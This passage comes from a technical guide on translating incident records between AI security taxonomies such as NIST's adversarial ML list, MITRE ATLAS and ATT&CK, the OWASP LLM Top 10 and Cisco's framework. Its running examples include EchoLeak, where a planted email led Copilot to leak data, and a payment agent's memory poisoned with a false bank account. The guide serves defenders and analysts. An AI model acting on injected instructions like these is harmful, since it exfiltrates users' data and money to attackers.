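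| Missing | Adversarial fine-tuning has no NIST entry | The attack disappears unless someone writes "no match" |

A many-to-one translation, such as merging five kinds of poisoning into one category, is safe if the reader needs only a total. The reverse, a one-to-many translation, requires information that the broad category doesn't contain, such as whether the attacker controlled the labels on the data. A translator who always picks the most common of the five kinds will add false detail to the table.

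Kiribuchi and colleagues name two attacks that the NIST report doesn't cover:

- code injection;
- adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a model further to undo its safety training.

They name five that ATLAS lacks:

- attribute inference, in which an attacker works out a hidden fact about a person in the training data;
- property inference, which concerns the training data as a whole;
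- prompt stealing, in which an attacker recovers a prompt from the output it produced;
- adversarial fine-tuning;
- Rowhammer, which changes bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring ones.

These gaps date from June 2025. ATLAS has grown considerably since then, so a translator should check the current release before writing "no match". A gap can also reflect a scheme's scope rather than an oversight, and one person may record a gap where another records a broader match. In the guide's first table, prompt stealing corresponds to NIST's entry for data extraction, but it has no counterpart in the second.

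### Why errors grow along a chain of mappings

If a company has mappings from scheme A to B and from B to C, joining them to avoid comparing A with C directly can produce false matches. For example, two tables by Kiribuchi and colleagues map their single type "prompt injection" to six NIST entries and four ATLAS techniques, respectively. Joining the tables pairs every one of those entries with every one of those techniques, giving 24 apparent matches.

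Many of these pairs are wrong. One pairs NIST's entry for extracting a prompt with ATLAS's RAG Poisoning, which means planting content where a model will retrieve it. For EchoLeak, the chain starts at indirect prompt injection and leads to four techniques: LLM Prompt Injection, LLM Jailbreak, Extract LLM System Prompt and RAG Poisoning. LLM Prompt Injection fits, and RAG Poisoning arguably does, because Copilot retrieved the planted email. The other two don't describe EchoLeak. Such errors can arise even if both of Kiribuchi and colleagues' tables are correct.

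Mapping a record through a broad entry is unreliable when both schemes have narrower entries under it. If A is narrower than B and B is narrower than C, then A is narrower than C. But if A and C are both narrower than B, that doesn't tell us how A and C relate. For example, an attack by email and an attack by calendar invitation are both prompt injections, so mapping through "prompt injection" would relabel one as the other.

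Ordinary mistakes also accumulate when a record is translated through several schemes in turn. If each mapping gives the right entry 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of two mappings is right about 81 percent of the time and a chain of three about 73 percent. These figures are rough, because errors may occasionally cancel out or the same difficult cases may fail at every step.

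A chain of mappings from one scheme to the next stops where a match is missing. For example, someone might go from OWASP's Prompt Injection entry to CWE-1427, and from there to D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences. But D3FEND's page for that weakness, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, lists no related defences or attacks. A report generated automatically from this chain would show no controls for prompt injection, even though the original OWASP entry recommends several.

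### OWASP's crosswalk to 25 frameworks

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, is much larger. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ISO standards, ATLAS and the EU AI Act. A compliance officer can look up a risk from an OWASP list and find the controls that another framework requires without reading all 25.

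Most of these mappings link a vulnerability to a control, which implies only that the control should help. Mappings between two lists of attacks are different. For example, someone who maps membership inference to NIST's entry of the same name is claiming that the two mean the same thing.

The EchoLeak labels illustrate the difference. Reddy and Gujral map each step of the attack to controls in SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. For the email with hidden instructions, they list input validation, spam protection and monitoring. But they also assume that the email gets past the victim's standard spam filters because it looks like ordinary business mail. A company could truthfully report that it had spam protection, mark that control as met in its crosswalk, and still be exposed.

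The mapping is more useful for deciding where a control might have the most effect. Reddy and Gujral list two of the controls, information flow enforcement and boundary protection, for three of the six steps: the link, the image and the Teams route. A security manager with a limited budget could reasonably start with those two controls, then test whether the company's versions would have blocked the request through Teams.

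OWASP also publishes smaller mappings. It maps the 2026 LLM list to NIST, ATLAS, CWE and its own agentic list, and describes a "bidirectional" crosswalk between the agentic list and AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents. Readers can start from either side of the crosswalk, but converting a record and then converting it back can lose information. If one requirement addresses three risks, a reader who goes from one of those risks to the requirement and back will find all three.

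A mapping between two schemes applies only to specific versions of them. In the 2023 edition of the OWASP list, which Reddy and Gujral used, LLM08 is Excessive Agency, but in the 2026 edition it is Hidden Context Exposure. A program that matched only the codes would treat the two as the same category and mistranslate the record. Mappings to ATLAS need particular care because ATLAS has monthly releases.

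### How well ATLAS cases fit the OWASP list

One way to test a crosswalk is to try to label real cases from one scheme with the other's categories. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, examined 52 ATLAS case studies against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. Their abstract calls the alignment "substantial but uneven", gives no figures, and identifies three kinds of gap.

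Some OWASP categories are underrepresented in ATLAS, perhaps partly because of the kinds of case that MITRE collects. For example, a chatbot that misinforms a customer by accident belongs in OWASP's Misinformation category, but ATLAS is about attackers. A small number of ATLAS cases for a category therefore doesn't show that the problem is rare.

The second gap concerns vulnerabilities specific to one type of input, or modality, such as text, images or sound. A sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign clearly fits in ATLAS but has no place on a list of risks for LLM applications.

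The third gap is attackers' preparation, which the OWASP list doesn't capture. In ATLAS, the tactics Reconnaissance, Resource Development and AI Attack Staging have 8, 10 and 6 techniques, or 24 of the matrix's 111 technique entries. A few of those techniques, such as publishing poisoned data, may still fit an OWASP category. In EchoLeak, somebody had to find wording that Microsoft's filter would miss, presumably by testing on their own Copilot account. An ATLAS record has a column for that work, but the OWASP labels cover only what happens from the email's arrival onward.

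This last gap matters only to some readers. A developer can fix the link filter without knowing how the attackers practised, but an investigator who wants to catch the next attack earlier would lose most of the useful evidence if the record contained only OWASP labels.

The study compares two schemes on published cases, so it doesn't show how well either one covers attacks in general. Both could omit the same new attack and still agree on every case in the study.

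### Measuring what a translation loses

*Conditional entropy* is a measure of how uncertain someone still is about one label after learning another. The unit is the bit. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and two bits is that of a choice among four equally likely options. If the techniques under a given target have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty that remains once the target is known is

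H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

The matrix by Iyer and colleagues is detailed enough to try out a translation. Of its 507 leaves (narrow classes of attack), 377 are ways of bypassing a model's safety training. Suppose a record gives both the target and the technique, and a translator keeps only the target.

| Technique | Leaves under safety bypass | Share | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
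| Instructional | 78 | 20.7% | 0.47 |
| Persuasion | 108 | 28.6% | 0.52 |
| Obfuscation | 125 | 33.2% | 0.53 |
| Cross-modal | 53 | 14.1% | 0.40 |
| Model internals | 13 | 3.4% | 0.17 |
| Total | 377 | 100% | about 2.1 |

A reader who knows only the label "safety bypass" is about as uncertain of the technique as if there were four equally likely methods (2^2.08 ≈ 4.2). That is a serious loss for a tester, because a filter for disguised text won't stop an attack that uses persuasion.

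Repeating the calculation for all four targets and averaging the results, weighted by number of leaves, gives 1.98 bits of uncertainty about the technique. Without knowing the target, the uncertainty is 2.43 bits. Knowing the target therefore removes less than half a bit, so it is little help to an analyst in reconstructing a lost technique.

The loss in the other direction is smaller. If a translator keeps the technique and drops the target, about 0.75 bits of uncertainty about the target remain, mainly because about three-quarters of all the leaves are safety bypasses, so "safety bypass" is usually a good guess. The figure doesn't measure how serious each mistake is. Confusing a stolen contract with a rude answer might add little to the average, but the difference would matter legally to the company.

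Leaf counts show how many distinct methods Iyer and colleagues put in each cell, not how often attackers use them, and a method with one leaf could account for most real attacks. EchoLeak, like the stranger's email, is information theft by indirect injection. That cell is empty, so anyone who used the counts to guess EchoLeak's technique from its target would give the right answer a probability of zero. The calculation shows how much detail a translation drops from this catalogue, and a company would have to repeat it with its own incidents to find out how much detail it would lose.

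### A procedure for translating records

Most of these losses are avoidable if the company keeps the original evidence. An analyst can work as follows.

1. Write down what happened in plain words, with times, components and results, before choosing any label. Keep that description for as long as the record exists, and store the attack input itself under restricted access.
2. Label the incident in each scheme directly from the description. Use another scheme's label only if the description has been lost.
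3. Allow several labels, and say which step or property each one describes. If a chart needs one label per incident, choose a main label by a written rule.
4. Record the scheme's version next to every label, along with the name of whoever assigned it.
5. When mapping one entry to another, mark the second as exact, broader, narrower or absent. Write "not checked" where nobody has looked, so that readers don't mistake it for "absent".

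Here is how the fifth step might look for NIST's entry for indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015, 2025 edition). The judgements are the author's own.

| Scheme and version | Nearest entry | Compared with the NIST entry |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS 2026.07 | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Exact |
| OWASP LLM Top 10, 2026 | LLM01 Prompt Injection | Broader |
| Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, 2026 | Instructions hidden in calendar invitations | Narrower |
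| MAESTRO's seven layers, February 2025 | None | Absent |

Some pairs overlap without either containing the other. Indirect prompt injection and MITRE's CWE-1427 are probably such a pair, because the CWE entry also covers instructions that a user types directly, and some indirect injections may come from a different weakness. None of the four marks fits such a pair, so the analyst should add a sentence explaining the overlap and refer readers who need certainty to the original description.

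## Replacing or revising a scheme

When a publisher reassigns its codes, a company's old records can become misleading. Suppose the mail assistant could send mail to any address without approval, and its developers filed this finding in 2025 as "LLM06", which was then OWASP's code for Excessive Agency. In 2026 OWASP reassigned the code to Unbounded Consumption, so a new colleague who looks it up will think the assistant runs up large bills.

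Four kinds of change cause most of these errors:

- *renumbering*: a category keeps its meaning but gets a new code, and its old code may go to another category;
- *renaming with a new scope*: a category gets a new name and covers more or fewer cases than before;
- *merging*: the publisher combines several categories into one;
- *splitting*: the publisher divides one category into several.

If a revision only renumbers categories, a program can convert between the old and new numbers with a lookup table. A merger matches several old categories to one new category. A split matches one old category to several new ones, so analysts have to go back to the original records to decide where each belongs.

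### Three editions of the OWASP list

| Code | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
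| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
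| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

OWASP kept all ten categories in 2026, according to Real Python's reference page for programmers, *OWASP LLM Top 10*, but Citadelo's comparison of the last two editions shows that eight of the ten codes changed meaning. Only LLM01 has had the same heading in every edition.

OWASP's codes change because they are also ranks. When Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third, it got a new code, and so did the three entries it passed. MITRE's technique numbers aren't ranks, so MITRE can keep them when priorities change. Invicti avoids confusion by writing the year after an OWASP code, as in "LLM08:2026".

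Three headings from 2023 have no entry of their own in the later editions. Real Python describes Model Theft as dropped, but part of it survives under Unbounded Consumption, which covers attackers who copy a model by querying it heavily. Stealing the model's file from a server doesn't use unusual amounts of resources, so it fits the new heading badly. Overreliance is closest to Misinformation, although the emphasis has moved from the person who trusts an answer to the answer itself. Insecure Plugin Design has no single successor. A plugin with too many permissions now belongs under Excessive Agency, one that runs the model's output unchecked under Improper Output Handling, and one from a malicious supplier under Supply Chain.

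System Prompt Leakage became Hidden Context Exposure in 2026. According to Invicti, the old entry covered only the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), while the new one covers any hidden operational context. An analyst can therefore move any old finding to the new heading, but some new findings won't fit the old one. The number of findings may also rise in 2026 simply because analysts now count more kinds of leak.

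Readers can at least see from the new name that something has changed. Prompt Injection kept its name and code, but Akamai, an internet-security company, says the 2026 entry defines the attack surface more widely. Improper Output Handling has also widened. Invicti reports that it now explicitly covers renderers that fetch things automatically, such as a mail program that loads every image in a message. Reddy and Gujral labelled EchoLeak's image step only as Sensitive Information Disclosure, but an analyst using the 2026 edition would probably add Improper Output Handling.

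### How MITRE split a tactic

MITRE made a larger change to ATT&CK in version 19, released on 28 April 2026. Until then, the tactic Defense Evasion covered both hiding from security tools and disabling them. MITRE replaced it with two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Stealth covers attackers who blend in with normal activity while the tools keep running, and Defense Impairment covers attempts to break the tools so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening.

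*MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), from D3 Security, which sells software to security teams, describes the migration table that MITRE published in two machine-readable formats. The table shows what happened to every technique in the old tactic. The changes include all four kinds that break existing records.

| Before version 19 | From version 19 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (TA0005) | Stealth (TA0005) and Defense Impairment (TA0112) | Split |
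| Impair Defenses (T1562) and two of its sub-techniques | Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) | Merger |
| The other sub-techniques of T1562 | New codes under Defense Impairment | Renumbering |
| Exploitation for Defense Evasion (T1211) | Exploitation for Stealth (T1211), with a new counterpart, Exploitation for Defense Impairment (T1687) | New name and narrower scope |

MITRE also retires entries in three ways. A *revoked* entry, such as T1562, is replaced by another, and software can follow the link to the new one. A *deprecated* entry has no replacement, and a *deleted* one is no longer in the data. MITRE can restore a deprecated entry, as it did in version 20 with a technique for attacks on mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11, so companies have reason to keep their old labels.

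Most technique codes stayed the same in the migration, and MITRE carried old cases over to the new entries. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (April 2026) lists the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply as an example, so an investigator who knows only the new code can still find that attack.

The problem is that MITRE reused the code TA0005, which used to mean Defense Evasion, for Stealth. A search for TA0005 still runs without an error after the change, but it returns a narrower set of new events. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of its security software, explains that each alert keeps its own copy of the label. When a team corrects a detection rule, only later alerts get the new label. The archive then contains both old Defense Evasion alerts and new Stealth alerts under TA0005.

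Elastic suggests searching for the two new tactics, TA0005 and TA0112, together. This keeps the count fairly continuous with the old Defense Evasion count, although it misses the few techniques that MITRE moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation. Some techniques now belong to both new tactics, so counting distinct alerts avoids the double counting that would come from adding the two totals.

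Elastic updates its prebuilt rules automatically, but customers have to remap the rules they wrote themselves. For each of those still under Defense Evasion, they must decide whether the attacker was hiding or disabling something. The answer isn't always clear, because MITRE limits Stealth to techniques that leave security controls and monitoring feeds alone, yet its description of Exploitation for Stealth includes suppressing logging. Two analysts could easily assign the same log-stopping exploit to different tactics. Deleting evidence is also hard to classify. MITRE puts the selective removal of traces under Stealth, while Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) gives deleting logs as an example of Defense Impairment.

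Anything a company has built on ATT&CK also needs to be kept current. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Best Defense Is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK* (2024) warns that ATT&CK changes twice a year while the tables linking it to security controls fall out of date. The Center's *Get in Sync with ATT&CK* (2025) describes a tool it offers that lists the differences between any two versions.

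Related schemes may change at different times. The July 2026 release of ATLAS still included Defense Evasion three months after ATT&CK retired it. A company that shows both schemes on one dashboard must either merge the two tactics that replaced it in ATT&CK for display or split its ATLAS records by hand.

### Moving 100 findings to a new edition

Suppose a company skipped OWASP's 2025 edition and now moves from the 2023 list to the 2026 one. It has 100 findings from the second half of 2025 filed under Insecure Plugin Design. The numbers in this example are invented.

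| First look at the record | Findings | What the analysts do | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It clearly states that the plugin had permissions it didn't need | 60 | Change the label | Excessive Agency: 60 |
| It says only that the plugin did something unsafe | 25 | Reread the full description | Excessive Agency: 15; Improper Output Handling: 10 |
| It describes an ordinary login fault that had nothing to do with the model | 15 | Keep the old label and add "no match" | None: 15 |

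At 20 minutes each, rereading 25 findings takes a little over eight hours. If the company had kept only the labels, the analysts would have to guess. Putting all 25 under Excessive Agency, the more common answer, would mislabel ten of them. Dropping the 15 without a match would make it look as if the company had found only 85 problems.

The greater danger is misreading the trend. Suppose the company had 80 findings under Insecure Plugin Design in the first half of 2025 and 90 under Excessive Agency in the first half of 2026, with no other findings under Excessive Agency in these periods.

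| Half-year | Insecure Plugin Design | Excessive Agency | Line if the split is ignored | Repaired line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 80 | Not labelled | 80 | 60 (estimate) |
| Second half of 2025 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 75 |
| First half of 2026 | Not used | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Measured the same way, findings rose from 75 to 90, or by 20 percent. Treating Excessive Agency as simply the new name for Insecure Plugin Design hides this rise, because it produces a series of 80, 100 and 90 in which the last two numbers count different things. The problem then seems to have peaked, and an executive might reasonably stop paying for work on permissions.

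The repair is possible because findings from the second half of 2025 have labels from both editions. Of those in the old category, 75 percent belong under Excessive Agency. Applying that share to the first half of 2025 gives 0.75 × 80 = 60, and the repaired line rises steadily.

The 60 is an estimate. With 100 findings, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share runs from about 66 to 83 percent, or 53 to 66 findings. There would still be a rise anywhere in that range. There might be no rise if the company was using very different plugins in early 2025, since the share could then have been different too. Rereading twenty or thirty of the earlier findings would be a quick way to check.

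A company that knows a new edition is coming can make the switch easier by giving every finding both the old and new labels for one quarter. Analysts then choose the new label while they still remember the case.

### One framework for everything

A company that wants to avoid migrations and mappings might prefer to replace all its schemes with one. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) at Cisco, a network equipment and security company, propose a four-level framework for this purpose in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*.

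| Level | Number of entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: why the attacker acts | 19 | OB-001 Goal Hijacking |
| Technique: how | 40 | AITech-1.2 Indirect Prompt Injection |
| Subtechnique: a variant | 112 | AISubtech-1.2.2 Obfuscation |
| Procedure: the exact implementation | Not catalogued | One particular way of encoding the text |

Chang and colleagues leave out procedures because there are too many and they change too quickly. They add 22 types of supply-chain threat and 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, and link both lists to the main hierarchy.

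They argue that existing schemes each cover only part of the problem, and rate them on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | MITRE ATLAS | NIST's taxonomy | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | No | Partial | No |
| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Whole life cycle | Partial | Yes | Partial |
| Multiple agents and tools | No | Partial | Partial |
| Several kinds of input, such as text and images | No | Partial | No |
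| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Unified integration | No | Partial | No |

Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven dimensions, but Chang and colleagues chose the dimensions and did the rating themselves, which makes the result less impressive. At least one rating also seems too harsh. ATLAS gets "No" for agents and tools, though MITRE had added agent tools and poisoned agent memory to it three months before the report appeared, so "Partial" would have been fairer. Chang and colleagues also criticise OWASP for covering only ten risks, but managers use the list because it is short.

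Their most distinctive claim is that the framework joins security and safety. They define security as protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, loss of service and tampering, as well as keeping people accountable for what the systems do. They define safety as systems behaving ethically, reliably and in line with human values. The safety part has 25 categories of harmful content, from hate speech to unauthorised medical advice.

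Covering attacks and harmful content in one scheme is useful in testing. If someone uses a jailbreak to get hate speech, a tester can record both the method (AITech-2.1) and the result (AISubtech-15.1.9) in the same scheme. The framework has five jailbreak subtechniques and 25 content categories, which gives 125 combinations to test. A team using separate schemes for attacks and content would have to work out those combinations itself.

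The framework also handles two of the running examples fairly well. An analyst could classify the stolen contracts under AISubtech-1.2.1 (instructions in indirect prompt injection) and AISubtech-8.2.3 (data exfiltration through an agent's tools). The false bank account in the payment agent's memory, which is hard to place among NIST's classes, fits AISubtech-5.1.1 (memory injection).

The objectives work less well. Chang and colleagues define them as the attacker's ultimate goals, but Jailbreak and Supply Chain Compromise are ways of reaching a goal. The label for the false bank account belongs to the objective Persistence, although the attacker wanted money. Chang and colleagues assign each technique only one main objective, which they acknowledge is a simplification. They put Detection Evasion under Supply Chain Compromise while noting that it helps with nearly every other objective. A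 chart of incidents by objective would therefore be a poor guide to what attackers want.

Accidents cause a similar problem. Chang and colleagues accept that harmful content doesn't always come from an attack, but they put all 25 content categories under one of the 19 attacker objectives. A chatbot's mistake about a medicine is therefore classified as an attack even when no attacker caused it.

Adopting one vocabulary reduces the number of mappings only if everyone switches to it. Five schemes have 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 pairs that someone might need to map, and a single scheme has none. But if the company's customers still ask about the OWASP list and other responders still share ATLAS records, Cisco's framework becomes a sixth scheme, and the number of pairs rises to 15.

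Replacing ATLAS with it would also barely reduce the number of entries, since its objectives, techniques and subtechniques total 171, against 178 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS. An executive would get 19 unranked objectives instead of ten ranked risks. Cisco's lists for supply chains and the Model Context Protocol do include severity levels, but Chang and colleagues leave overall priorities to each organisation. A responder would lose the order of events, since the two labels for the stolen contracts cover the start and end of the attack but not the mailbox search in between. Numbering the labels by step would restore some of that order.

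A scheme's codes can also be unstable. The main text and the appendix of Chang and colleagues' report use some codes differently. OB-002 is data theft and OB-005 is system manipulation in the main text, but they are Jailbreak and Persistence in the appendix. The main text also connects OB-005 to the security requirements of the EU AI Act, so a compliance officer who copied the code could cite the wrong threat. The differences are probably left over from an earlier draft, but they have the same effect as a renumbering, so a record that uses these codes should include the full name and the date.

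Cisco controls its AI framework and could shape the categories around its own products or stop updating them. OWASP's practitioners vote on their list. MITRE has an advisory council for ATT&CK with members from government, industry and academia, but MITRE makes the decisions. One advantage of control by a single company is that it can add a new threat without waiting for a vote.

A shared vocabulary is most useful when other people already use it. MITRE cites a 2022 survey in which more than 80 percent of North American organisations called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations strategy. Chang and colleagues published their report with their framework's first release, too early for comparable evidence. They say their plans for shared test suites and a common format for exchanging incidents depend on other organisations' help. A company considering the framework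 could ask its customers, suppliers and incident-response firm whether they would accept the framework's codes. If they wouldn't, the framework may still be useful within a testing team that covers both attacks and harmful content, with OWASP or ATLAS labels on anything shared outside the company.

### Replacing one kind of scheme with another

A company can also save effort by dropping one of the five kinds of scheme and relying on another. The table lists the gains and losses for each pair. Reversing the direction of a replacement swaps the last two columns.

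| Old scheme | New scheme | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk list | Architecture-level threat list | A place in the design for each check | An order of priority that managers can use |
| Risk list | Attacker-model taxonomy | A definite attacker to test against | The ranking, and harm that no attacker caused |
| Risk list | Payload catalogue | Inputs that a tester can run today | Problems that no input reveals, such as a compromised supplier |
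| Risk list | Attack-chain matrix | The steps of an attack, and what to log at each | The ranking, and a summary short enough for an executive |
| Architecture-level threat list | Attacker-model taxonomy | How much knowledge and access the attacker needs | The component that needs the control |
| Architecture-level threat list | Payload catalogue | Evidence of how the finished system responds | The chance to find flaws before anyone builds the system |
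| Architecture-level threat list | Attack-chain matrix | Methods that attackers or researchers have used, arranged by aim | Threats specific to this design that nobody has tried yet |
| Attacker-model taxonomy | Payload catalogue | The exact input, so that others can repeat the test | What the attacker knew, and most attacks on training |
| Attacker-model taxonomy | Attack-chain matrix | What happened before and after the main attack | A precise statement of the attacker's knowledge, which test results need |
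| Payload catalogue | Attack-chain matrix | What the attacker did once the input had worked | The wording or disguise that got past the filter |
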